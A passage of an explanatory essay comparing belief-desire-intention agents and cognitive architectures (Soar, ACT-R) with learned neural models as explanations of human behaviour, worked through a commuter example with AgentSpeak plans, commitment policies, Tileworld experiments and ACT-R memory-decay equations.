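# Belief, goal and plan models as explanations of behaviour, compared with learned models

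## What it means to explain behaviour by beliefs, goals and plans

People usually explain what someone does by saying what that person believes, wants and intends. Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology, and courts, schools and clinics also depend on it. Since the late 1980s, some AI researchers have built programs that store beliefs, goals and the plans they have adopted, and reason from these to their next action. One argument for this design is that people work the same way, so the programs help to explain people and are easy to understand. A rival approach trains a neural network on records of behaviour without writing any beliefs or goals into it. Its defenders point out that such networks often predict people better, and they ask what more an explanation should do. The two sides disagree partly about the data and partly about what counts as an explanation.

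Ana usually takes the train to work. One morning she hears that the line is closed, and she walks to the bus stop.

A neighbour who sees Ana go past the station can easily explain why. Ana wants to get to work, believes that the trains are not running and that the bus goes the same way, and so has decided to take the bus. Her belief about the closure explains why she changed her route. Her goal, which is the same as on any other morning, explains why she is travelling at all. Her decision explains why she will wait at the stop and not keep reconsidering a taxi.

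According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), a mainstream view in analytic philosophy is that the neighbour is applying a theory. The neighbour attributes attitudes such as belief and desire to Ana, specifies their content ("the line is closed"), and knows how such attitudes bear on one another. On this view, the neighbour can also use the theory to predict what Ana will do. If the neighbour learns that she has heard the news, the neighbour will expect to find her at the bus stop. Philosophers dispute whether "belief" names a real cause inside Ana or is only a useful device for predicting what she does, but the neighbour can use the theory without settling that.

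### Explicit and learned models

In an explicit model, the designer writes beliefs, goals and plans as separate items that a person can read. The best-known models of this kind are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose design is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, defines the three parts. Beliefs are the agent's view of the world, which may be partial or wrong. Desires are the states of the world it aims to bring about. Pursuing an intention typically means that the agent has selected a plan to execute.

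*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) defines such a robot as M = ⟨S, B, G, Π⟩, where S is the set of possible states of the world, B is the robot's current beliefs, G is its goals, and Π is a set of ready-made plan outlines. A program in Ana's place would hold "the line is closed" in B and "be at work" in G, and Π would contain one plan for taking the train and another for taking the bus. A programmer could pause the program on the way to the bus stop and find each of these. The program makes its choice through a separate process, a repeated cycle of updating beliefs and selecting plans.

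The stored items can be numbers instead of sentences. *Active Inference* (2026) describes agents in which the counterpart of belief is a probability distribution over hidden states of the world, and the counterpart of desire is a preference, fixed in advance, over what the agent will observe. Such an agent might assign a 98 per cent probability to the line being closed. Researchers in that field disagree over whether the preference is a real counterpart of desire or just another expectation. The model is explicit either way, because the designer gave every variable its role.

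A learned model gets its behaviour from training. In a neural network, simple units pass activation along weighted links, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs for its inputs (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). A network trained on a few million commutes might well give the bus stop a high probability for someone with Ana's history on a morning with a closure, without being told that a closed line makes a train ticket useless. Centaur, a language model further trained on about ten million choices from psychological experiments, is a learned model.

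The distinction concerns only what the designer wrote. A learned model may still contain something that functions as a belief about the line. Finding out requires experiments on the network's internals, whereas the programmer of an explicit model can inspect its beliefs directly.

### Five things "explains" can mean

Saying that a model explains Ana's behaviour could mean at least five things, and the claim may be true in one sense but not in the others.

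Saying that a model explains Ana's behaviour could mean that it predicts what she will do next, such as which way she will turn at the corner, given her past and this morning's news. This is the easiest claim to check, but psychology has often neglected it. *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017) criticises research programmes that have intricate theories of mechanism but little or unknown ability to predict what people will do.

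A larger claim is that the model reproduces whole patterns of behaviour. This can be tested by running it for a simulated year and checking whether the simulated Ana is late about as often as the real one, and whether she keeps taking the bus for a few days after the line reopens. In such a run the model builds on its own earlier choices, so small errors can pile up that never show when it predicts one real step at a time. Planners and social scientists want models that reproduce whole patterns when they simulate crowds or towns. *Social Simulation for Analysis, Interaction, Training and Community Awareness* (Padgham, Singh and Zambetta, 2015) proposes BDI agents for this purpose because reactive rules were becoming too crude.

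Explaining behaviour can also mean saying what would have happened if a belief or a goal had been different. If Ana had missed the announcement, she would have gone to the station. If she had had the day off, the closure would have made no difference to her. Folk psychology readily gives these answers, but a model's accuracy on ordinary days does not guarantee that it can give them too. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan until they predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced legal but unusual detours, performance collapsed. The street map they reconstructed from the predictions contained streets and flyovers that could not exist. The experiment changed routes and not beliefs, so it is only a related case, but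 a model of Ana could similarly have an excellent record on her normal commute and be useless on the day the line closes.

An explanation can also describe the mechanism, meaning the parts and operations inside Ana that produced the turn towards the bus stop. A model can be right about every act and still be wrong about the mechanism. For a learned model, van Duijn and colleagues distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. If a researcher could read "line closed" from the network's activations, that would show only that the network encodes this information. To show that the network uses it, the researcher has to alter it and see whether the predicted route changes.

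Finally, explaining behaviour can mean giving the agent's reasons. A colleague asks Ana why she came by bus, and she says that the line was closed. Her answer presents taking the bus as sensible given what she believed and wanted, and it fills a gap in what this particular listener knows. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) builds on this point. It calls an agent's behaviour explicable when the person watching correctly understands the agent's intention, and it treats spoken explanations as a supplement for when the watcher does not. A neighbour who hasn't heard about the closure may wonder why Ana is walking away from the station, while one who has heard needs no explanation. A reason can satisfy the listener and still be false, for example if Ana had wanted to take the bus all week and the closure was only an excuse.

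### Marr's levels

Cognitive scientists still sort such claims using a scheme proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. He distinguished three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information, and used a supermarket cash register as his example. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because, among other reasons, buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not matter. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, including the notation and steps it uses. The implementation level covers what carries out the steps, such as gears or transistors. The three levels are only loosely tied, since many procedures compute the same sums and many materials can run the same procedure.

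Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress the "why" at the computational level, which they think most commentators overlook. Explaining the why requires looking at the device's surroundings and the task it faces there. At the computational level, Ana has to reach work by whatever route is open, given what she has heard. The algorithmic level would specify whether she compared several routes or followed an old rule, "no train, take the bus", and the implementation level would describe her neurons.

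Predicting Ana's next act belongs to the computational level but covers only half of it, because the model matches acts to situations without explaining why those acts suit the task. Reproducing her whole pattern of behaviour also belongs to this level. It can provide clues about the algorithm, since different procedures produce different errors, but they need careful interpretation. For example, some of Centaur's training data include response times. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that a response time Centaur produces is predicted text, not a measurement of how long any process took.

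Explanations that name the mechanism belong to the algorithmic level and, where brains or chips matter, to the implementation level. Ana's reasons belong to the computational level because they show why her act made sense. If she also means that those reasons caused the act, she is making an algorithmic claim as well. Claims about what would happen under a different belief can belong to either the computational or the algorithmic level. Working out what would be sensible for someone who had not heard the news is computational, while deleting the stored belief from a program and observing the result is algorithmic.

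Griffiths and colleagues observe that choosing a formalism does not commit anyone to a level of analysis. Logic can describe the right solution to a problem, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps in somebody's head, and behaviour that fits the logic is compatible with both. "Ana acts on her beliefs and goals" has the same two readings. It may mean that she does what a sensible person with those beliefs and goals would do, or that states inside her play those roles and cause what she does. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes a matching point about learned models, which can solve the same task as people but use different representations and search strategies.

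### The argument for explicit designs, and the reply

The case for building AI from beliefs, goals and plans can now be set out in steps.

1. People act on beliefs, goals and plans. (Empirical, although what counts as having a belief is a philosophical question.)
2. A model with the same parts as the thing it models explains that thing better than a model without them. (Philosophical.)
3. An AI system built from beliefs, goals and plans is therefore a better model of people. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
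4. Such a system is itself explicable, because people already explain one another in these terms. (Empirical: one can test whether users understand it.)

The reply has the same form.

1. Learned models predict and reproduce human behaviour better than models with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. (Empirical.)
2. A model that predicts and reproduces behaviour has explained it, and nothing further remains to be done. (Philosophical.)
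3. Learned models therefore explain people better. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
4. So the way people work is no reason to build AI from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. (Follows from 3, if explaining people was the reason for building it that way.)

The claim that people act on beliefs, goals and plans seems safe at the computational level. But explicit models can share parts with people only if people have those parts, and recent neural networks make that harder to infer from behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues argue that behaviour once counted as evidence for symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways, now also comes from networks whose designers built in no symbols. About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. They conclude that symbolic accounts are still appropriate at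 the computational level but need new evidence at the algorithmic level. They also concede that language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that the networks acquired these abilities from material produced by symbolic systems, including human language. Their evidence, which concerns symbols in general, weakens the inference from sensible behaviour to stored beliefs, but it does not show that Ana has no lasting intention to take the bus.

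The two philosophical premises conflict directly. Orr and colleagues, several of whom have long worked on cognitive architectures (fixed sets of memories and processes proposed as common to all human thinking), hold that any theory of cognition must rest on mechanism. Their best argument is that every serious theory of memory rules out certain results, such as memories becoming more available as time passes or people remembering long lists better than short ones, while Centaur could be trained to fit such data as readily as real data. They also ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur's predictions had been at chance, and whether the fault would lie in the training data, the network design or some of the 70 billion parameters.

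This is a good reason to deny that prediction alone explains a mechanism, but it is not evidence that the explicit models have the right mechanism. A theory that rules out many outcomes can still be wrong. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, warn that much of what psychologists study may be too complicated for any model that people can understand. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) says that accepting this too quickly means swapping one black box, the brain, for another of comparable complexity. Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, propose pursuing both aims together.

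The reply also does not refute one step of the original argument, that an explicit system might still be easier to understand even if learned models outperform it in every comparison on human data.

### Three questions

That last point shows that the argument mixes three questions. The first is how people act, which psychologists answer with experiments on choice, memory and planning. The second is how people explain other people's behaviour, which concerns the neighbour's thinking, not Ana's. The third is how AI should be built, which depends on what the system is for, what it costs and who has to check it.

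Advocates of BDI agents often argue that the design has its roots in folk psychology, so its concepts match the words people use about their own reasoning, and that it therefore suits models of human behaviour. The match is real, and it helps anyone who has to interview an expert and turn the answers into a program. But it is evidence about how people explain behaviour rather than about what produces their behaviour. The neighbour could describe Ana in terms of beliefs and goals even on a morning when she walked to the bus stop out of habit and had not thought about the trains.

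How to design the route-planning assistant on Ana's phone is a separate question from how Ana thinks. Its makers might give it explicit beliefs about closures because Ana will want to know why it sent her to the bus, and that would be a sound reason even if nothing in Ana's head resembled those beliefs. They might equally train a network on past journeys because it finds faster routes. Evidence that people store and consult plans would not decide between these designs unless the assistant was meant to imitate Ana.

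## How a belief-goal-plan agent decides, step by step

Once a BDI agent has chosen a plan, it normally keeps to it instead of working out its best action afresh at every moment. The plan also limits what the agent considers next. The idea comes from Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats human intentions as parts of larger plans that people have only partly worked out.

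### What intentions add to beliefs and desires

Bratman argues that intentions about the future have a function of their own, contrary to an older view that an intention is just a suitable pair of belief and desire. On the older view, Ana's intention to take the bus would consist of her wish to get to work and her belief that the bus goes there. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman illustrates his point with his plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening.

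The plan requires Bratman to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out, however comfortable it is. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only when choosing between these two, and that weighing is the kind of reasoning that theories of belief and desire describe.

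Two demands on plans produce this pattern. A person's plans have to be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, so existing intentions rule some options out. The person also has to work out the means of carrying out a plan by the time they are needed, so forming an intention gives them further problems to solve. Neither demand applies to mere desires. Ana can want to be both at work and in bed at nine, but she can't sensibly plan both, and wanting to be at work does not oblige her to look up the bus times.

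Intentions also persist, which matters because thinking takes time and the world can change in the meantime. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) complained that both decision theory and AI had largely neglected this problem. Decision theorists took a list of options as given and asked which was best. Most AI planning programs searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, on the assumption that nothing would change during the search. If Ana compared every route again at each corner, she would miss the bus. Her colleagues also could not arrange a meeting around her arrival. Bratman counts this need for coordination as a second reason for having intentions.

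Persistence can lead an agent to pass up an option it would have preferred on reflection. Suppose that someone on her way to the theatre learns that there is also a string quartet concert that evening, which she would have chosen if she had stopped to think. Bratman holds that it can still be reasonable for her to go to the theatre, as long as she would gain less by switching than she would lose by rethinking the evening. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which gives no general reason to act once the view behind it proves wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison leaves out what a person loses by reopening the question. People seldom calculate that loss, since doing so would also take time. They rely on habits about what to reconsider, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they serve a person's desires in the long run.

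Bratman and colleagues outlined a program based on the theory. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, but a separate mechanism, the filter override, picks out conflicting options that deserve attention anyway. When the override lets a conflicting option through, the agent reconsiders its plan and is being "cautious". Otherwise it carries on with the plan and is being "bold".

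Their example is Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that brings a replacement picture tube to a broken display. If Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down, reconsidering is worthwhile, because adjusting the contrast is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. If Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, a long comparison might show that repair is slightly better, but replacing the tube without making the comparison would have got the robot to its next job sooner. No designer can build an override that makes the agent reconsider exactly when doing so is worthwhile. They point out that an agent that could tell this in advance might as well adopt the new option straight away.

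Some philosophers, including David Velleman, hold that an intention is just a combination of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, thinks this hardly matters for AI, because plain desires and intentions play different roles in the program, which is reason enough to store them separately. It matters more to anyone who offers the program as a model of people. Bratman's argument is largely that a creature with limited time would benefit from having intentions. Whether people do have such states is an empirical question, and Cariani refers readers to the philosopher Richard Holton for psychological evidence that they do.

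### The cycle, with Ana as the program

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky of the research institute SRI International introduced working software of this kind in 1987. Their Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) mixes planning with acting, so it may have only a partial plan at any moment. In its best-known application, it looked for faults in the space shuttle's thrusters. Mission controllers wrote the procedures, and the system held more than 1,000 facts about the thrusters as its beliefs. In 1996 Anand Rao created AgentSpeak, a small logic-based programming language with the main features of PRS.

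An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a context and a body. The trigger is an event, such as a new goal or a new belief. The context is what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable, and the body lists the steps. In the notation, a plus sign marks something newly acquired and an exclamation mark a goal, so `+!reach(work)` is the event of acquiring the goal of reaching work, while `+line(open)` is the event of coming to believe that the line is open. A capitalised word such as `Place` stands for anything that fits. Ana's commute might look like this:

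```
P1  +!reach(work) : line(open)    <- !go(station);  take(train).
P2  +!reach(work) : line(closed)  <- !go(bus_stop); take(bus).
P3  +!go(Place)   : at(home)      <- walk(corner); walk(Place).
P4  +!go(Place)   : at(corner)    <- walk(Place).
P5  +line(open)   : at(corner)    <- drop(reach(work)); !reach(work).
```

These are recipes that Ana knows. They become intentions only when she adopts them, which happens in a cycle that the interpreter, the program that runs the plans, repeats for as long as the agent is active:

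1. It updates the agent's beliefs with whatever has come in. New beliefs and new goals count as events.
2. It picks one event and collects the plans whose trigger matches.
3. It discards any of these whose context does not fit the agent's current beliefs.
4. It chooses one of the remaining plans, by default the one that comes first in the program.
5. It adds the chosen plan to an intention, which is a stack of unfinished plans. A plan for a subgoal goes on top of the plan that needed it, and a plan for an event from outside starts a new stack.
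6. It executes one step of one intention and begins again.

Suppose Ana is at home, has heard about the closure, and has only plans P1 to P4. The table traces her morning. It omits changes in her position, which are also events, because they don't trigger any plan.

| Cycle | Event | Plans with a matching trigger | Plan adopted | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+!reach(work)` | P1, P2 | P2, because she believes the line is closed | sets the subgoal `!go(bus_stop)` |
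| 2 | `+!go(bus_stop)` | P3, P4 | P3, because she is at home | `walk(corner)` |
| 3 | `+line(open)` | none | none | `walk(bus_stop)` |
| 4 | none | none | none | `take(bus)` |

After the second cycle, Ana has a single intention made of two plans. P3 is on top, with the walk from the corner to the bus stop still to do, and P2 is underneath, with the bus ride to follow. At the corner, a passer-by tells her that the line has reopened. The interpreter replaces `line(closed)` with `line(open)`, finds no plan for this event, and continues the walk. It checked P2's context only when it adopted the plan, so Ana takes the bus even though she believes the trains are running.

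This is a crude sort of persistence, because nothing in these four plans makes the agent respond to new information. Bratman thinks that people also usually keep their intentions without deliberating, but that their habits make them respond to some kinds of new information.

P5 supplies one, a filter override that the programmer has written by hand for a single piece of news. With P5 in the program, the event in the third cycle has a matching plan, and its context holds because Ana is at the corner. P5 starts a second intention, and its opening step deletes the intention to reach work by bus. The interpreter has to run the new intention first, or Ana may walk on to the bus stop before P5 takes effect. In the fourth cycle, P5 again sets the goal of reaching work. P1 fits this time because she believes the line is open. P1 sets the subgoal of going to the station, P4 takes her there from the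 corner, and she catches the train. If she had received the news a minute later, at the bus stop, the context of P5 would have been false and she would have taken the bus.

The cycle gives Ana two of the three properties Bratman requires of intentions. Her plans persist, and they create subgoals that she must find a way to achieve. But plain AgentSpeak lacks the third, a compatibility filter that rules out options that conflict with existing intentions. Suppose Ana also had a plan for accepting invitations, and a friend asked her to breakfast at the hour when she was due at work. Unless the programmer had prevented the clash, the interpreter would add breakfast as a separate intention and might alternate between the steps of the two.

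### Three degrees of commitment

The trace shows that it makes a large difference when an agent lets go of an intention. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three policies in a formal logic. They picture the future as a tree whose branches are the courses that events might take. Something is inevitable if it holds on every branch and optional if it holds on at least one. With φ for what the agent intends, ◇φ for "φ at some time" and U for "until", the policies are:

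- **Blind:** INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ)]
- **Single-minded:** INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) or not BEL(optional ◇φ))]
- **Open-minded:** INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) or not GOAL(optional ◇φ))]

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it stops believing that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps its intention only as long as what it intends is still one of its goals. The logic does not allow an agent to have goals it believes are unachievable, so an open-minded agent also gives up an intention it believes it cannot achieve.

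Applied to Ana's intention to take the bus, the policies give these predictions:

| What Ana hears on the way | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line has reopened | takes the bus | takes the bus | takes the bus, unless going by bus is no longer a goal of hers |
| The buses have stopped too | waits for the bus | gives up the bus | gives up the bus |
| She has the day off | takes the bus | takes the bus | goes home, if she no longer wants to travel |

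After news of the reopening, Ana would still intend to take the bus under either blind or single-minded commitment, because the bus is still a possible way to travel. If she then read a notice at the stop that the buses were no longer running, a single-minded Ana could drop the intention. A blindly committed Ana could keep it only by refusing to believe the notice, because the logic requires agents to believe that whatever they intend is possible.

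Rao and Georgeff single out as particularly interesting a mixed policy in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. If Ana followed this policy, she might give up going to work, but she would not switch back to the train as long as she was still going.

Rao and Georgeff also prove that a single-minded agent will eventually believe it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and keeps the relevant beliefs. It will actually succeed only if its beliefs are also true, including those about how its plans will turn out, and they concede that real agents often cannot meet this condition.

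One could compare these predictions with what commuters do, but Rao and Georgeff use the categories to demonstrate their logic, and they say the list is neither exhaustive nor sufficient to describe realistic agents. The definitions also don't answer Bratman's main question. They specify when an intention ends, but not whether Ana should stop at the corner and reconsider the train.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

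Researchers have studied that question by simulation. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a robot and a world built for this purpose, and experimenters can adjust both. The robot moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested agents in a simplified world where they scored by reaching holes before the holes vanished. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps an agent carried out before it planned again. The boldest agents finished each plan before reconsidering, and the most cautious reconsidered after every step. They measured success as the proportion of available points an agent collected. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious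 ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed rapidly, because they found out sooner that a hole had vanished or that a better one had appeared.

The original Tileworld gave an agent very little to deliberate about because every goal was of the same type, so Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors, repeated the experiment in a richer version. The robot now had to watch its fuel, could build stockpiles of tiles, and earned more for a tile whose shape matched the hole. Her paper, *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, compares 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials for each combination and 80,000 time steps per trial.

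More committed agents tended to score higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again, but it never reversed. At the slowest and fastest settings it was not statistically significant. Pollack attributes this pattern to two opposing effects. A faster world presents more options and leaves less time to consider them, so the agent gains more by ignoring some of them. But it also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it loses more with each opportunity it ignores.

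Pollack regards the result as a replication, and it does replicate the finding that commitment is generally valuable. In fast-changing worlds, however, Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents overtook the bold ones, while Pollack's least committed agent never overtook the most committed. The experiments did not compare quite the same thing, because they defined filtering somewhat differently and Pollack's most committed agent occasionally reconsidered mid-plan. Both studies support Bratman's claim that commitment helps an agent whose thinking takes time. Neither involved people, so they cannot show that human intentions work this way.

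There is still no generally accepted rule for when to reconsider. Cariani finds that the proposals detailed enough to use are either tied to one task or so demanding that the agent might as well deliberate in full. He suggests instead that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For Ana, that could be arrival time. She should think again if a board at the corner shows that the train would get her in half an hour earlier, but keep walking if she would need a timetable and two phone calls to work out the difference.

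### What the basic design leaves out

The basic BDI design has no mechanism for learning from experience, so Ana's program makes the same choices on the hundredth morning as on the first. If announcements that the line has reopened usually turn out to be false, she will keep believing them.

She also cannot invent a plan. If neither trains nor buses are running one morning, she can act on her belief that there is a bicycle in the hall only if the programmer has written a plan for cycling. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, most BDI systems use plans fixed in advance. The original designers deliberately left out planning ahead because choosing a ready-made plan is quick, but the agent may then start something irreversible without first considering the consequences.

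Her beliefs have no degrees. She either believes `line(closed)` or doesn't, so she cannot be 70 per cent sure of it and leave early just in case. She also has no emotions, so a humiliating scene on yesterday's bus would not affect this morning's choice. The program is therefore a thin model of a commuter.

Researchers have worked on the lack of learning more than on any other omission. The 2025 survey reports dozens of new frameworks every year that add machine learning to BDI agents, and it sorts existing work by whether the learned model serves the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. At the start of the cycle, a neural network can turn camera images or written messages into beliefs, which is hard to do well with hand-written rules. Later in the cycle, reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards, can estimate which actions lead to a goal.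 If Ana learned this way from her arrival times, she might discover that walking to the next bus stop is quicker on wet days, even though nobody had written a plan for it. Reinforcement learning therefore also partly fixes the lack of new plans.

However, the survey includes systems whose designers never called them BDI agents. Some of these use a language model and store their description of the world as text, which the survey treats as the counterpart of beliefs. The number of systems in the survey is therefore better evidence of interest in learning agents than of how many BDI programs now learn.

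The active inference agents described earlier are built to store degrees of belief as probabilities, and some BDI variants attach a strength to each belief. Other variants add emotions that influence which goal the agent pursues. The survey's search terms all concern learning and related techniques, so it doesn't show how far work on emotion has progressed.

Each learned component makes the program harder to read. If a neural network adds `line(closed)` to Ana's beliefs, a programmer can still see the belief and follow its effect through P2 to the bus stop, but there is no written rule to show why the network added it. The greater concern in the survey is a further step, termed eliminativism, in which developers stop representing beliefs, goals and intentions at all once a learned model performs well.

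## How well explicit architectures have modelled people

The designers of BDI agents seldom checked whether their programs behaved like people. Psychologists, meanwhile, were building explicit programs as models of human thinking.

Work on explicit architectures goes back to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. In 1973, as Orr and colleagues recount, Newell complained that research on human thinking consisted of isolated findings, each with its own small model. He proposed a unified theory of cognition, in which a single set of mechanisms would account for memory, problem solving, language and the rest of human thought.

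Small models can each fit their own experiment and still be impossible to combine. In Newell's example, a theory of short-term memory might correctly predict which words people recall from a list, yet imply that they have too little memory to follow a story. Newell thought psychologists should have to show that someone with the memory they described could function intelligently. The conflict becomes clear when one program has to both recall the list and read the story.

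Newell published two overlapping lists of 13 criteria for such a theory, in 1980 and in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. The developers of ACT-R, one of the two leading cognitive architectures, later condensed them into twelve, which they called the Newell Test. The theory should describe a system that can:

1. behave flexibly, so that the same system can learn almost any task
2. operate in real time, at human speed
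3. act in ways that serve its needs
4. use a vast amount of knowledge
5. cope with errors and unexpected events
6. combine different kinds of knowledge, as people do in inference and analogy
7. use natural language
8. show self-awareness
9. learn from its environment
10. acquire abilities through development, as children do
11. arise through evolution
12. run on a brain.

These criteria mostly concern what a mind can do, and a system could meet all of them and still work quite differently from a human one. ACT-R's developers accepted this, and they also required a theory to match the details of human behaviour. When they ranked their own theory's record across the twelve, it did best on real-time operation and worst on evolution, with language, self-awareness, development and the brain also near the bottom. (Centaur's makers have since claimed that their model meets most of the criteria.)

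*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) disputed Newell's case for unification, arguing that he had not overcome the difficulties that troubled psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. It also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A program will not run until its author has filled in many details, including some that are not part of the theory, so it can be hard to tell which details produced a good result. The paper did not conclude that unified theories were impossible.

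### Soar and ACT-R

Newell's own candidate was Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. In a Soar model of Ana just after she hears that the line is closed, working memory holds this news, her goal of getting to work and what she can see around her. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), Soar tests its rules against working memory in parallel but selects only one operator, such as "go to the bus stop", in each decision cycle.

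If the rules do not settle which operator to select, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate in which Ana can work out what to choose, for example by imagining each route in turn. Soar stores the result as a new rule (a process called chunking), so the next time the line closes she can head for the bus without thinking it over. Plain AgentSpeak would take the first plan that fitted, without learning anything from the choice.

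ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, has two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts in records called chunks, which are unrelated to Soar's chunking. Procedural memory holds production rules of the form "if this is the situation, then do that". Separate modules for vision, movement, memory and other functions exchange information with the rules through buffers. Each buffer can hold at most one chunk, as *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) explains, so ACT-R's working memory is very small. At any moment, Ana can have one current goal and one fact she has just recalled.

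Only one rule can fire at a time, and each firing takes 50 milliseconds. When several rules fit, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility, a running estimate of how well the rule has worked, with some random noise added. Recall takes additional time, so if Ana's next rule depends on whether the line is open, it can't fire until she remembers. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) points out that if another rule fits before then, it will fire instead, so if a bus pulled up while Ana was still trying to remember, she might get on. With practice, ACT-R can merge two rules into one that skips the recall between them, which makes the behaviour faster.

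*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) treats the two architectures as similar enough to be versions of one "Common Model of Cognition". Unlike BDI, both are theories about people. The BDI model began as a philosophical idea, although *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) calls it "rooted in human psychology". It doesn't specify how long a human decision takes, and an AgentSpeak cycle lasts as long as the computer takes to run it.

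They also differ over intentions. An AgentSpeak agent never forgets a plan on its stack. ACT-R once had a similar stack of goals, but its developers dropped it. In ACT-R now, a goal that Ana sets aside is a memory like any other, and she may fail to recall it. ACT-R models of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs, go wrong where the solver has to recall several goals, and people go wrong in the same places. This supports the idea that people store goals and return to them, but it suggests that human goals are more easily forgotten than the intentions in a BDI program.

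### How a memory fades in ACT-R

Each fact in declarative memory has an activation, which depends on how recently and how often the person has used it. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, give the equations for activation A and recall time T:

A = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + …)

T = F × e^−A

The times since each use are t₁, t₂ and so on, d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5, and F converts activation into seconds. Suppose Ana heard about the closure 100 seconds ago and read a message about it 10 seconds ago. The recent use contributes 10^−0.5 = 0.316 and the older one 100^−0.5 = 0.100. Their sum is 0.416, so the activation is ln(0.416) = −0.88. *A computational investigation of sources of variability in sentence comprehension difficulty* (2017) uses F = 0.2. With that value, Ana needs 0.2 × e^0.88 = 0.48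 seconds to recall that the line is closed. The rule that acts on this fact takes another 0.05 seconds.

The same equations cover other cases:

| Ana's uses of the fact | Sum | Activation | Recall time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds ago only | 0.100 | −2.30 | 2.00 s |
| 10 and 100 seconds ago | 0.416 | −0.88 | 0.48 s |
| the same two uses, 90 seconds later | 0.173 | −1.76 | 1.16 s |
| the same two uses, an hour later | 0.033 | −3.41 | 6.0 s |

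ACT-R also has a threshold below which recall fails. If the modeller set it at −3 and ignored noise, Ana would no longer remember the closure after an hour.

Anderson justified this equation by its fit to data and by interpreting activation as the log-odds that the person will need the fact now. An activation of −0.88 means odds of 0.416 to 1, or a probability of about 29 per cent. On this view, forgetting is useful because information tends to become less relevant with time, and a good memory makes the facts most likely to be needed the easiest to retrieve. In Marr's terms, the equation describes an algorithm and also has a computational-level explanation.

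For any F and any positive d, the equation rules out a memory becoming more available through disuse. Every term shrinks as time passes, so the sum can grow only if Ana uses the fact again. Once d is 0.5, the theory also fixes the ratio between recall times. Ana should take 2.4 times as long in the third row of the table as in the second, whatever the value of F.

The prohibition applies only to this part of activation. The full equation adds a contribution from whatever the person is attending to, so seeing the station could bring the closure back to mind after an hour. The decay rate is not quite settled either. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), an outsider's review, found that some of the literature treated it as a constant, while elsewhere it varied from one use of a fact to the next.

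Because the mechanisms run together, a change in one affects the others. The 2017 study models people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. If their rules fire more slowly than other people's, the words they have just heard have longer to decay, so recall may be slower and fail more often, an effect that a separate theory of memory would not predict.

### Tests against children's reasoning

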